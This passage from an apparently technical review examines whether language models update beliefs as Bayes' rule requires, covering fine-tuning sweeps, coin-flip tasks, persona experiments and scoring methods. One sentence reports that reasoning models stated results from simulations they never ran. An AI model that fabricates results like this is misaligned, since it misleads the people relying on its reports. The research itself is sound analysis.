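With only these two hypotheses, the first three rounds are evidence against Axolotl and the fourth is almost neutral. If every round contained the same number of words, all seven together would still slightly favour the ordinary assistant. Just ten words from the first round would put the odds at about 7,000 to 1 against Axolotl. A Bayesian choosing between two fixed sources would therefore not drift gradually towards Axolotl over this sequence.

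Other hypotheses fit the data better, such as a writer who merely likes vowels or one whose habit is getting stronger. Without a stated list of hypotheses, we can't say what the correct belief after round 4 is. The experiment shows that earlier descriptions can speed up later training, which was its purpose, but not whether the model updated by the right amount.

### What a round can stand for

Even if every round contained equally strong evidence, its effect on the model would depend on how the experimenter trained it, most obviously on the learning rate. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on narrow data such as unsafe medical advice, using learning rates across six orders of magnitude. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that topic and on others. The rates of unsafe advice varied widely between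 settings, whereas a Bayesian given the same examples would reach the same posterior every time.

They also found a pattern that could help with iteration sweeps. They plotted the rate on one topic against the rate on another after applying the *probit* transformation, which stretches rates near 0 and 100 percent much as log odds do. For a given pair of topics, the points fell close to a single line, largely regardless of the model, learning rate or length of training. A model's progress along that line may therefore measure its training better than the number of rounds does. Models that show a behaviour equally often are easier to compare than models that have had the same number of rounds.

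However, the line predicted unsafe advice only moderately well for models left out of the fit. It also changed with which layers the researchers trained. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Nothing in Bayes' rule corresponds to the choice of layers. All the runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary between runs with different seeds.

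Models that fit the training data equally well aren't necessarily equivalent either. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four small models at various learning rates and compared them at points where they fitted the data equally well. Those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal activity had moved further from that of the original model. In the chatbot sweep, a high learning rate might teach the model to use vowels but also make it forget the chatbots' descriptions, including who Axolotl is.

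The method of fine-tuning matters too. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. At three times LoRA's best rate, some runs produced models that predicted new examples worse than the starting model did. In most of their runs, as in those of Mukherjee and colleagues, the learning rate fell towards zero during training. This means the last examples in a round change the weights much less than those in the middle, and a new round usually restarts the schedule. An experimenter might then mistake the schedule's effect for a primacy effect in the model's beliefs.

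Repeated data causes a different problem, because a model that counts it as new evidence can make a huge error. If a model counted the same ten low numbers from the softened version as new evidence on each of five passes, the probability of Marrel would fall to about 3 in 10 million instead of 5 percent.

The effect of repeating training data varies with the task. O'Neill and colleagues found that the fit to new examples got worse after about two passes, while extra fresh examples improved it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could be trained for up to 64 passes over the data before overfitting. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns training on long written reasoning, repeating examples substantially improved performance. So the number of passes can't serve as a measure of evidence, since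 extra passes may improve a model, make it worse or do very little.

Finally, training can change what a model says without changing much else. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B for three passes on 300 in-character answers for each of their historical personas. When the prompt also described the persona, the models identified as that person 98 percent of the time. Probes placed the persona's outdated beliefs only 0.05 closer to truth than before, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When challenged, the models stood by those beliefs only 14 percent of the time. This isn't evidence against persona inference, because a model can believe that Darwin is the speaker without believing what Darwin believed. But it is a reason not to treat a high rate of in-character answers as a sign of any other strong belief.

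### A cleaner sweep

A better test would vary the number of fine-tuning rounds while keeping the generators the same. The experimenter would first fine-tune each model on descriptions of Tovin and Marrel, including their exact probabilities, and check that it predicts the right numbers when given each name. Later rounds would contain only numbers. Half of the models would learn the names swapped, to cancel any preference for one name.

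The softened version is too informative for this purpose. Numbers from Tovin carry 0.15 nats each on average, so a single round of 50 would take an even prior past 0.999. The personas need to overlap much more. Suppose Marrel still rolls a fair die, while Tovin gives each number from 1 to 4 a probability of 0.18 and gives 5 and 6 a probability of 0.14 each. A low number then adds 0.077 nats for Tovin, and a high one subtracts 0.174. If every round has 36 low numbers and 14 high ones, it adds 0.33 nats:

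| Rounds completed | Correct log odds for Tovin | Correct probability of Tovin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 2.31 | 0.91 |

Each round should use new numbers in a new random order. The readout has to be the names rather than the model's prediction of the next number, because training directly teaches the model to produce 72 percent low numbers, whether or not it infers anything about Tovin.

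A model is unlikely to match the table exactly, since a higher learning rate could double every shift, but the experimenter can still test the relative sizes of the shifts. Rounds with 40 low numbers and 10 high ones carry 1.33 nats of evidence, so at the same learning rate they should move the log odds about four times as far as the standard rounds. This prediction assumes that the learning rate has the same effect on strong and weak evidence, which the experiment could refute.

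A round of opposing evidence, with 32 low numbers and 18 high ones, favours Marrel by 0.68 nats. Two standard rounds and one of these, in any order, should therefore leave the model almost where it started. In a rough precedent, Cocola (2025) fine-tuned a model for four passes to prefer risky options and then for four to prefer safe ones. On one of two datasets, the model's risk-taking and persona shifted together and peaked at the end of the first phase. So later training can reverse a shift, but nobody knows whether the two phases carried equal evidence.

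A separate group of models should go through matched rounds of neutral data, such as 35 low numbers and 15 high ones, which carry only 0.08 nats of evidence per round. The neutral rounds have the same format, length and number of training steps as the real ones, so they should cause about the same amount of forgetting. Subtracting the neutral group's change from the other group's leaves the effect of the evidence, provided that forgetting adds the same amount to the log odds in both. Mixing some of the original descriptions into every round would also help, since *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that replaying earlier data significantly reduces forgetting.

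The standard and neutral rounds differ by one number in 50, so the effect of any single round would be very hard to see. After seven rounds, the groups should be 1.76 nats apart. The number of models needed depends on how much the results vary between trainings. If the standard deviation were 0.5 nats, 25 models in each group would give the difference a standard error of 0.14 nats. Each model should have its own random seed and order of numbers, because asking one trained model more questions doesn't measure the variation between trainings. A final group could train once on all 350 numbers in shuffled order. Bayes' rule predicts the same result for that group as for the seven separate rounds.

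### Contrary evidence after fine-tuning

Another approach is to fine-tune a model towards a persona and then test how easily a prompt can shift it away. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts about the notorious historical figure from their prompt experiments. They made five passes, or *epochs*, over the facts and saved the model after each one. Then they filled the prompt with evidence against the persona, in the form of answers that an ordinary assistant would give. For example, the assistant in the prompt is asked whether it wears glasses and replies that it is an AI and has no physical form.

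Besides the persona's identity, they measured *alignment*, a score from 0 to 100 that another model gave to answers on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning had lowered this score. The table shows how much of the loss the contrary evidence recovered:

| Saved model | Identified as the figure before contrary evidence | Lost alignment recovered |
|---|---|---|
| After epoch 2 | 71% | 68% |
| After epoch 5 | 99% | 14% |

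Berczi and colleagues interpret this as a hardening prior. In the formula from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fine-tuning would raise $b$, the log prior odds for the persona, until the evidence in a prompt could no longer overcome it.

The numbers fit this reading quite well. Suppose that the alignment loss is proportional to the probability of the persona. Recovering 68 percent of the loss after epoch 2 then means reducing that probability from 0.71 to 0.23, which takes 2.1 nats of contrary evidence. The same evidence would reduce a probability of 0.99 only to 0.92, a recovery of 7 percent. The starting rate of 99 percent is also uncertain. If it rests on 100 answers, the true rate could be from about 95 to 99.8 percent, and the predicted recovery would range from 29 percent down to 1 percent. The observed 14 percent is well within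 this range. So the later model may have given the contrary evidence its full weight, but started with too high a probability for that evidence to make much difference.

The prior's rise is harder to justify. All five epochs used the same 90 facts, so a Bayesian would have finished updating after the first. Yet the model's log odds for the persona rose by about 3.7 nats between epochs 2 and 5, without any new information. The model may therefore update on the prompt as Bayes' rule requires, but start from a prior that training raised for other reasons. Testing this properly would require measuring the log odds for the persona directly at several amounts of contrary evidence. If the model does update this way, plotting the log odds against the amount of evidence should give parallel lines for the different epochs.

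In the models saved after epochs 1 and 2, four or eight contrary answers at first made the persona more likely, which counts against a simple version of the account. Berczi and colleagues think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data, and the effect of the format outweighed that of the answers' content until there were more answers. If so, the format is itself evidence for the persona, and testing neutral questions and answers in the same format would show how strong that evidence is.

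### Evidence from a separate context

Berczi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona in one kind of context and remain an ordinary assistant elsewhere. In the persona's context, it identified as the figure 60 percent of the time. Contrary evidence from that context reduced the rate to 0, but the rate rose to 72 percent after contrary evidence from outside it. They conclude that the model keeps a separate posterior for each context.

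The fall to 0 is far too large to be chance, but the rise might be. If each rate comes from 100 answers, as in their prompt experiments, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{100}} \approx 0.066$$

The 12-point rise is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 7 percent of the time. The 100 answers also come from only five questions, asked 20 times each, so the whole rise could come from the model giving the persona's answer to one question 16 times instead of 4.

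If the two posteriors are separate, evidence from one context should not change the posterior in the other. Berczi and colleagues state this principle, but they also treat the rise as support for it, arguing that ordinary answers outside the persona's context strengthen the contrast between the two. The principle predicts 60 percent, and the data don't clearly rule that out.

A real rise could still be Bayesian under other hypotheses. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the persona always appears in its own context and never outside it, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that it appears half the time everywhere. The persona then has a 60 percent chance of appearing in its own context. Each ordinary answer from outside that context is twice as probable under the first hypothesis, so one such answer raises the chance to 67 percent and two raise it to 75 percent.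 The same evidence would lower the chance if the second hypothesis were instead that the persona always appears everywhere, and a third were that it never appears.

So Bayesian updating could produce a rise, a fall or no change, depending on hypotheses that nobody specified beforehand. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to specify the hypotheses first and collect about 490 answers per condition, which would reduce the standard error of the difference to 3 points. They should also use more than five questions.

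## Comparing predictions with an exact posterior

If the experimenter fixes the hypotheses, priors and generators before a test, Bayes' rule gives one correct posterior for each set of data, and a score can measure how far the model's answer is from it. A score that measures only distance may not show whether the model reacted too strongly or too weakly to the data, because both errors can be equally large.

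### Distances from the correct answer

A common score is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$d(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\,p^*_i - p_i\,\right|$$

Here $p^*$ is the correct distribution and $p$ is the model's. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never assign probability to the same persona. With two personas, it is the gap between the correct probability of Tovin and the model's. In the softened version of the number task, three low numbers should raise the probability of Tovin, the narrow persona, from 0.50 to 0.71. If the model's probability stayed at 0.50, the distance would be 0.21.

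The same mistake looks much smaller in the model's predictions of the next number. If the model knows both generators, its prediction is 0.21 × 0.233, or about 0.05, from the correct one, because the two generators are only 0.233 apart. If a model predicts correctly under each hypothesis, its predictions are never further from the correct predictions than its beliefs are from the correct beliefs.

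Some tests compare only averages. The *error of the mean* is the absolute difference between the model's expected value and the correct one. Suppose the correct probabilities for a film getting one to five stars are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15, so the expected rating is 3.35 stars. A model that gives three stars a probability of 1 and a model that gives every rating a probability of 0.20 both have an expected rating of 3, so both have an error of 0.35. But their total variation distances from the correct distribution are 0.65 and 0.25, respectively.

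*From Prompts to Posteriors* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's answer from the correct one, $\sum_i p^*_i \ln(p^*_i/p_i)$, which penalizes ruling out a hypothesis too early more heavily than total variation distance does. Suppose Marrel's correct probability is 0.05. If one model gives Marrel 0.001 and another gives 0.000001, their total variation distances are both about 0.05, but their divergences are 0.15 and 0.49 nats. This matters if more numbers are coming, because the second model would need far more evidence to recover.

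All of these scores compare the model with the correct posterior, not the truth. Scores based on the truth can reward overreaction. Igoe and colleagues measured how far 16 experimental results moved each model's log odds towards the true answer. Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, moved furthest, by 4.37 decibans (1.0 nats), but its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 moved least, by 1.39 decibans (0.3 nats).

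### Regressing the observed update on the correct one

A distance has no direction, so it can't show whether a model updates too much or too little. A regression can. For each set of numbers, the experimenter calculates the correct change in log odds and measures the model's change from its own prior, then fits a straight line:

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = a + b\,\Delta_{\text{correct}}$$

The intercept $a$ is how far the model moves when the evidence favours neither persona. The slope $b$ is the share of the evidence that the model uses. A perfect Bayesian has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The slope is below 1 for a conservative model and above 1 for one that overreacts.

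The table works through an invented model that starts at even odds:

| Numbers seen | Correct change (nats) | Model's change (nats) | Correct probability of Tovin | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 low, 2 high | −1.81 | −0.78 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 4 low, 1 high | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3 low | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 10 low, 1 high | 1.80 | 1.38 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 10 low | 3.00 | 2.10 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

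The line through these points has an intercept of 0.30 and a slope of 0.60. The model drifts towards Tovin whatever the evidence, and it updates only 60 percent as much as it should. After three low numbers these two faults almost cancel, so an experimenter who tested only that case would think the model was nearly perfect. Its average total variation distance over the five cases is 0.08. A model that had no drift but doubled every update would also average 0.08, even though it would update too much instead of too little.

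Swapping the names between the generators helps to explain an intercept. If the drift follows the name, the model leans towards "Tovin" as the prompt gets longer, and if it follows the generator, the model leans towards the narrow persona. The data should also include evidence in both directions, because with only low numbers, a steady drift towards Tovin is hard to distinguish from a steep slope. Plotting the points also helps, because fitting a straight line to a curve can make a model that discounts later examples appear to discount all of them equally.

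*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a similar regression on people. It compares changes in their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy with the Bayesian changes, both in percentage points, and a slope of 1 is again the standard. Log odds suit the number task better, because a model that gives the evidence 60 percent of its proper weight has a slope of 0.6 in log odds whatever its starting probability, whereas its slope in percentage points depends on where it starts.

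A slope of 0.60 might come from the model's belief or from a readout that pulls every answer towards the middle. Li and colleagues separate these two explanations in their coin experiments by fitting one slope for the share of heads in the old record and another for the share in the new tosses. They use the ratio of the two slopes to calculate how much weight the model gives the old record. A readout that halved every response would halve both slopes and leave the ratio unchanged.

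The number task can use the same idea, with one slope for the evidence in the first ten numbers and another for the evidence in the next ten. For a perfect Bayesian, both slopes are 1. If both are 0.60, the readout could be causing the shortfall, but if the first is 0.30 and the second is 0.90, the model is giving recent numbers more weight. *Fooling Yourself* used a similar regression and found two opposite errors in people. Participants overreacted to each informative clue, which should have moved their log odds by 0.41, but their reported log odds also contracted towards even odds. With a single slope, these errors could have cancelled out and made the participants look roughly Bayesian.

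### Coin flips and a short memory

Gupta and colleagues tested small open models (up to 12 billion parameters) on coin flips with a known bias. Telling the models the coin's bias did little to correct their initial preference for heads. After a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", the base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent, whatever percentage the sentence stated. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated bias was 0 or 100 percent.

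The models may still have taken in the statement. Li and colleagues compared the probability of heads as the next token with the model's answer when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-token probability followed the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, but followed a stated rate with a slope of only 0.01. In the smaller models, the answers to the question followed stated rates much more closely than records. The gap narrowed in larger models. The written descriptions of the number personas, Tovin and Marrel, might therefore not affect a small model's next-number predictions, even if the model could answer questions about them.

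Actual flips worked better than statements in Gupta and colleagues' tests. As few as three example flips significantly reduced the total variation distance, though even 100 did not eliminate it. Larger models were no better at this. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was usually further from the correct distribution than the smaller ones. Results were similar for a six-sided die, where extra examples helped base models more than tuned ones.

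To test the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the coin came up heads 75 percent of the time for the first 50 flips and 25 percent for the rest. An observer who assumed that the bias was fixed would adapt very slowly, and would need about 50 flips from the second half to bring the estimate back down to 0.50. The models adapted faster, so Gupta and colleagues fitted a version of Bayesian updating that forgets. It keeps a running count of heads, $h$, and of tails, $t$, and multiplies both by a discount $\gamma$ before adding each new flip:

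$$h \leftarrow \gamma h + 1 \text{ if heads}, \qquad t \leftarrow \gamma t + 1 \text{ if tails}, \qquad P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary updating. With a smaller $\gamma$, the latest flip has weight 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. These weights add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the estimate is effectively based on about that many flips, even in a much longer sequence.

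| Model | γ before instruction tuning | Memory (flips) | γ after instruction tuning | Memory (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Two other models, Phi-2 and OLMoE, had no tuned version in the comparison. Phi-2 had a memory of about eight flips and OLMoE about one and a half. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction-tuned models generally have a much lower $\gamma$, but this is true of only two of the three pairs. In the third, tuning more than tripled the length of Mistral's memory.

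The paper concludes that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most of the error comes from poor priors. This is hard to accept for the later flips, because discounting shrinks the prior along with the old flips. With a $\gamma$ of 0.47, the prior has almost no influence after ten flips, so any error at flip 40 must come from the updating. A memory this short also makes the estimate very unstable. If a model with a $\gamma$ of 0.47 correctly estimates the probability of heads at 0.75, a single tails lowers its estimate to 0.35. With a $\gamma$ of 0.88, the estimate would fall to 0.66, and an observer who weighed 48 earlier flips equally would lower it by less than two percentage points.

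Some forgetting is reasonable, because the coin's bias did change. A Bayesian who thought the bias might shift would also give old flips less weight, so a $\gamma$ below 1 doesn't by itself violate Bayes' rule. But the bias changed only once in 100 flips, which can't justify a memory of two flips.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the method to a loaded die whose favoured face changes halfway and to draws from a bell curve whose mean changes. They tested the same three pairs of models as in the table. Every fitted $\gamma$ was below 1, and they describe lower values after instruction tuning as a consistent pattern, so Mistral's longer memory may be specific to the coin task. Their fit did not allow $\gamma$ to exceed 1, so random error could only make the models look more forgetful. They also describe the models as principled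 updaters, because the gap between a model and its best-fitting discounted filter was usually less than 13 percent of the total error. But the rest of the total is the filter's distance from the true distribution, and even a perfect Bayesian is some distance from it while still learning. Including that distance in the total lowers the percentage and may make the models look better than they are.

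One persona produces every number in the number task, so the model has no reason to discount earlier numbers. Zhang and colleagues' discount multiplies the old log odds by $\gamma$ before adding new evidence. Under that discount, the log odds for Tovin would level off at $0.30/(1-\gamma)$ in an endless run of low numbers. The probability of Tovin would never pass 0.92 with a $\gamma$ of 0.88, or 0.64 with a $\gamma$ of 0.47. The power-law discount that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to their questionnaires has no such limit, so a long sample-size sweep could distinguish the two kinds of discount.

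### Identifying a source and predicting its outputs

BayesBench tests models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Samanta and colleagues showed them 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time and asked them to predict the next flip after each part of the sequence. They compared these predictions with those of a Bayesian who starts with every bias equally likely. As the flips accumulated, the larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly than the smaller ones, though they often overreacted.

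The wording of the question may partly explain the larger models' overreaction. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the best guess for every flip is heads. An instruction-tuned model asked to pick A or B might therefore put nearly all its probability on the letter for heads even if it estimates the rate at 75 percent, much as GPT-4o did with Jang and colleagues' 70–30 mixture. Asking for the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips would avoid this.

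Accuracy also depended on how the flips were divided among messages. For Qwen 3B, the average error of the mean was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten per message and 0.18 with all 100 in a single message. Each prompt also gave the running totals of heads and tails, so trouble counting can't explain the differences.

In the film task, the models saw 50 ratings by a viewer of one of four types, then gave probabilities for the viewer's type and for the viewer's rating of another film. The table gives the total variation distance from the Bayesian reference on a scale from 0 to 100:

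| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| LLaMA 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| LLaMA 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

From LLaMA 3B to LLaMA 70B, the distance from the correct belief about the viewer's type falls from 61.4 to 45.4, but the distance from the correct prediction of the rating rises from 28.1 to 53.0. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring hidden structure and using it.

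In Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and LLaMA 70B, the distance for the rating is larger than the distance for the type. Errors about the type cannot explain this alone, because if a model predicted the rating correctly for each type, its distance for the rating could not exceed its distance for the type. These three models must also have mispredicted how the types would rate the film.

The models had little chance of getting that right, because the reference calculation always had more information than they did. The gap was widest for the film whose rating they had to predict. The reference used the types' full rating distributions for that film, while the prompt left out even their average ratings so that the models couldn't look up the answer. In the version reported in the table, labels also replaced the film's title and genres. The rating distances are therefore a poor measure of how well the models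 reasoned from the information they had.

Overconfidence might explain why the distance grows with model size. Missing information doesn't explain it, since every model had the same prompt. In the earlier example with a mean of 3.35 stars, the undecided prediction was at a distance of 0.25 and the certain one at 0.65. A larger model that settled on one rating would score worse than a small model that spread its guesses, even if both had the same expected rating. Comparing the errors in the models' expected ratings, or the spread of their predictions, would help test this.

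BayesBench's other two tasks vary how a person describes a situation. In one, a poster describes a social conflict in a neutral, self-blaming or defensive style, and the model predicts whether readers thought the poster was at fault. The style made no significant difference to the final verdict, but models that talked with the poster judged the poster less harshly than models given the same facts without a conversation. In the other task, patients exaggerate, play down or accurately report their symptoms. The best models gave the true style a probability of about 0.80 by mid-conversation, but their judgements of urgency improved little as the evidence grew. Neither task has an exact posterior, so these results can't show whether the models updated by the right amount.

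### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) first used the flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues later used to study model internals. Each of 624 simulated users has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. A Bayesian assistant starts with all 624 equally likely and drops those whose preferences conflict with the user's choices. It picks the user's preferred flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

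The language models learned much less. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 percent. The best of the eight, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45 to 58 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. Human participants rose from 39 to 47 percent.

The models may have started with a prior that fits real people better than the simulated users, but this would not explain why they failed to learn. When real people chose the flights, the untrained models did well from the start, probably because people predictably prefer cheaper flights, while many of the simulated users do not. A Bayesian with a prior that doesn't fit the users would still learn from enough choices, but extending the task to 30 rounds brought no meaningful improvement.

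Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on either the users' true choices or the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. The table shows final-round accuracy for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Original (%) | Trained on correct answers (%) | Trained on Bayesian guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |

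Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on all three tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that Gemma's agreement with the Bayesian assistant was close to chance before training. After training on the assistant's guesses, the models agreed with it about 80 percent of the time.

Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses works better than training on the correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the guesses teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs. Noise in the correct answers may also matter. After one round, many sets of preferences still fit the user's choice, so the same history can lead to different correct answers for different users, whereas the Bayesian assistant always gives the same recommendation. With enough examples, training on the correct answers should also produce the posterior predictive, as it does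 in pre-training, but Qiu and colleagues used only ten conversations per user.

The models were trained only on flights, so their gains on hotels and shopping suggest that they learned something more general than how to recommend flights. The shopping task uses real product descriptions and has no exact posterior, so its results show that recommendations improved, but not that they became more Bayesian.

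Agreement on the top choice also ignores how confident the model was. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked at the full probabilities when the fine-tuned Gemma models disagreed with the assistant. On average, the Bayes-trained model gave the assistant's second choice a probability of 52 percent and the assistant's last choice 17 percent, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the model trained on correct answers. The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were therefore somewhat closer to the Bayesian ranking.

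### Models that reason before answering

The models above are small, old or both, and most answered without written reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests newer models on invented proteins. The prompt gives a prior over eight protein classes and, for each class, the exact probabilities of the results of six experiments. The model chooses experiments and reports a posterior after each result. It can't rely on biology from its training data, because a program generates each set of proteins and a language model invents the names.

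Without reasoning, all five open-weight models diverged substantially from the correct posterior after a few experiments. The newer ones often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. Three of the five, two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen 3.6, have a reasoning mode. With it on, their divergence was close to 0 after any number of experiments, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. The weights were the same in both modes, so the improvement came from the written calculation.

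A harder version has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the solver has to approximate them by simulation. The reasoning models recognised this, but then reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and its divergence fell almost to 0.

Even the strongest current models can weigh the same evidence differently depending on how it is presented. Li and colleagues gave three of them 64 coin tosses, either as a full record or as totals. Both forms contain the same evidence, so both should get a weight of 64. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to that for both forms, but GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the record.

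Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, score decisions as well as beliefs. They divide the total loss from a bad decision into two parts:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{belief}} + R_{\text{opt}}$$

A model's loss has two parts. The first is the loss from acting on its stated belief instead of the correct posterior, and the second is the further loss from not acting on that stated belief. Suppose a bet wins one unit if Tovin is the source and loses two otherwise, and the correct probability that Tovin is the source is 0.71. Accepting the bet gains 0.13 units on average. A model that states 0.60 and refuses loses 0.13 because of its belief, while one that states 0.70 and refuses loses the same amount because it doesn't act on its belief. A model that states 0.95 and accepts loses nothing, so this score doesn't measure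 errors of belief that leave the decision unchanged.

Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, then asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when reasoning. With three or five features, their performance fell, mostly because their probability estimates were wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made poor decisions even on the simplest problems. When the prompt supplied the probability, it still chose the best action only 87 to 90 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues also trained models on beliefs alone or decisions alone, and found that improving one did not necessarily improve the other. The better recommendations that Qiu and colleagues report may therefore overstate how much the models' beliefs improved.

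Part of the loss on the harder problems may come from an assumption behind the reference answers. Sun and colleagues generated the data with a rule in which only the number of features present affects the outcome, but they didn't mention this in the prompt. A model could reasonably assume that some features matter more than others. When they recalculated the reference answers on that assumption, using the same data, the models' belief losses fell.

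## Checking consistency without an exact posterior

The number personas have an exact posterior because the experimenter wrote their generators. Suppose instead that a text could be by a chemist or a satirist. Nobody knows what prior the model should give each author, or how likely each would be to write a given sentence, so there is no correct posterior to compare the model's with.

It is hard to derive a prior from the training text. In principle, someone could count how often chemists and satirists wrote the documents in it and adjust for how reliable each source is. But companies rarely publish their training data, and estimates from similar public collections would be rough. It's also unclear what the model should be estimating. Suppose a prompt contains an article claiming that most surgeons in some country are women. A Bayesian estimating the true proportion would barely update, because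 the training text already contained far more evidence than one article, but a Bayesian predicting how the article continues should update a lot, because the article's author evidently believes the claim.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by checking the model's probabilities against one another. Bayes' rule specifies how a prior, a likelihood and a posterior must relate even if they are inaccurate, so the values a model reports for all three can violate the rule.

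### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues built such a test, the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, in their 2025 study of belief updates. In one example, the candidates are five authors. The prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability that a speaker who has named Austen goes on to say "I prefer reading subtle irony", and the posterior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after that remark. A separate copy of the model supplies each one. For a pair of candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, the model's own likelihoods give the expected update:

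$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The observed update is the change in log odds from prior to posterior. The coefficient is the correlation between the two over all pairs and pieces of evidence.

GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories, each with at least five candidates, twenty pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. This gave 6,460 cases. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families tested:

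| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the expected direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 64 |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70 |
| Falcon 3 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75 |
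| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76 |

Larger models were more coherent. The coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count, and it also rose with scores on four of six capability benchmarks. All the models were base models, small and old by today's standards, so the trend may not extend to current assistants.

A high coefficient doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. Suppose a model's updates are all exactly half as large as they should be. After ten low numbers in the softened version of the number task, its log odds for Tovin rise by 1.50 instead of 3.00, and it gives Tovin a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The points still lie exactly on a straight line, so the coefficient is 1, but the slope is 0.5 instead of 1. The slopes in the table run from about 0.30 to 0.48. Taken at face value, they mean that the models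 updated less than half as much as their own assessments of the evidence required.

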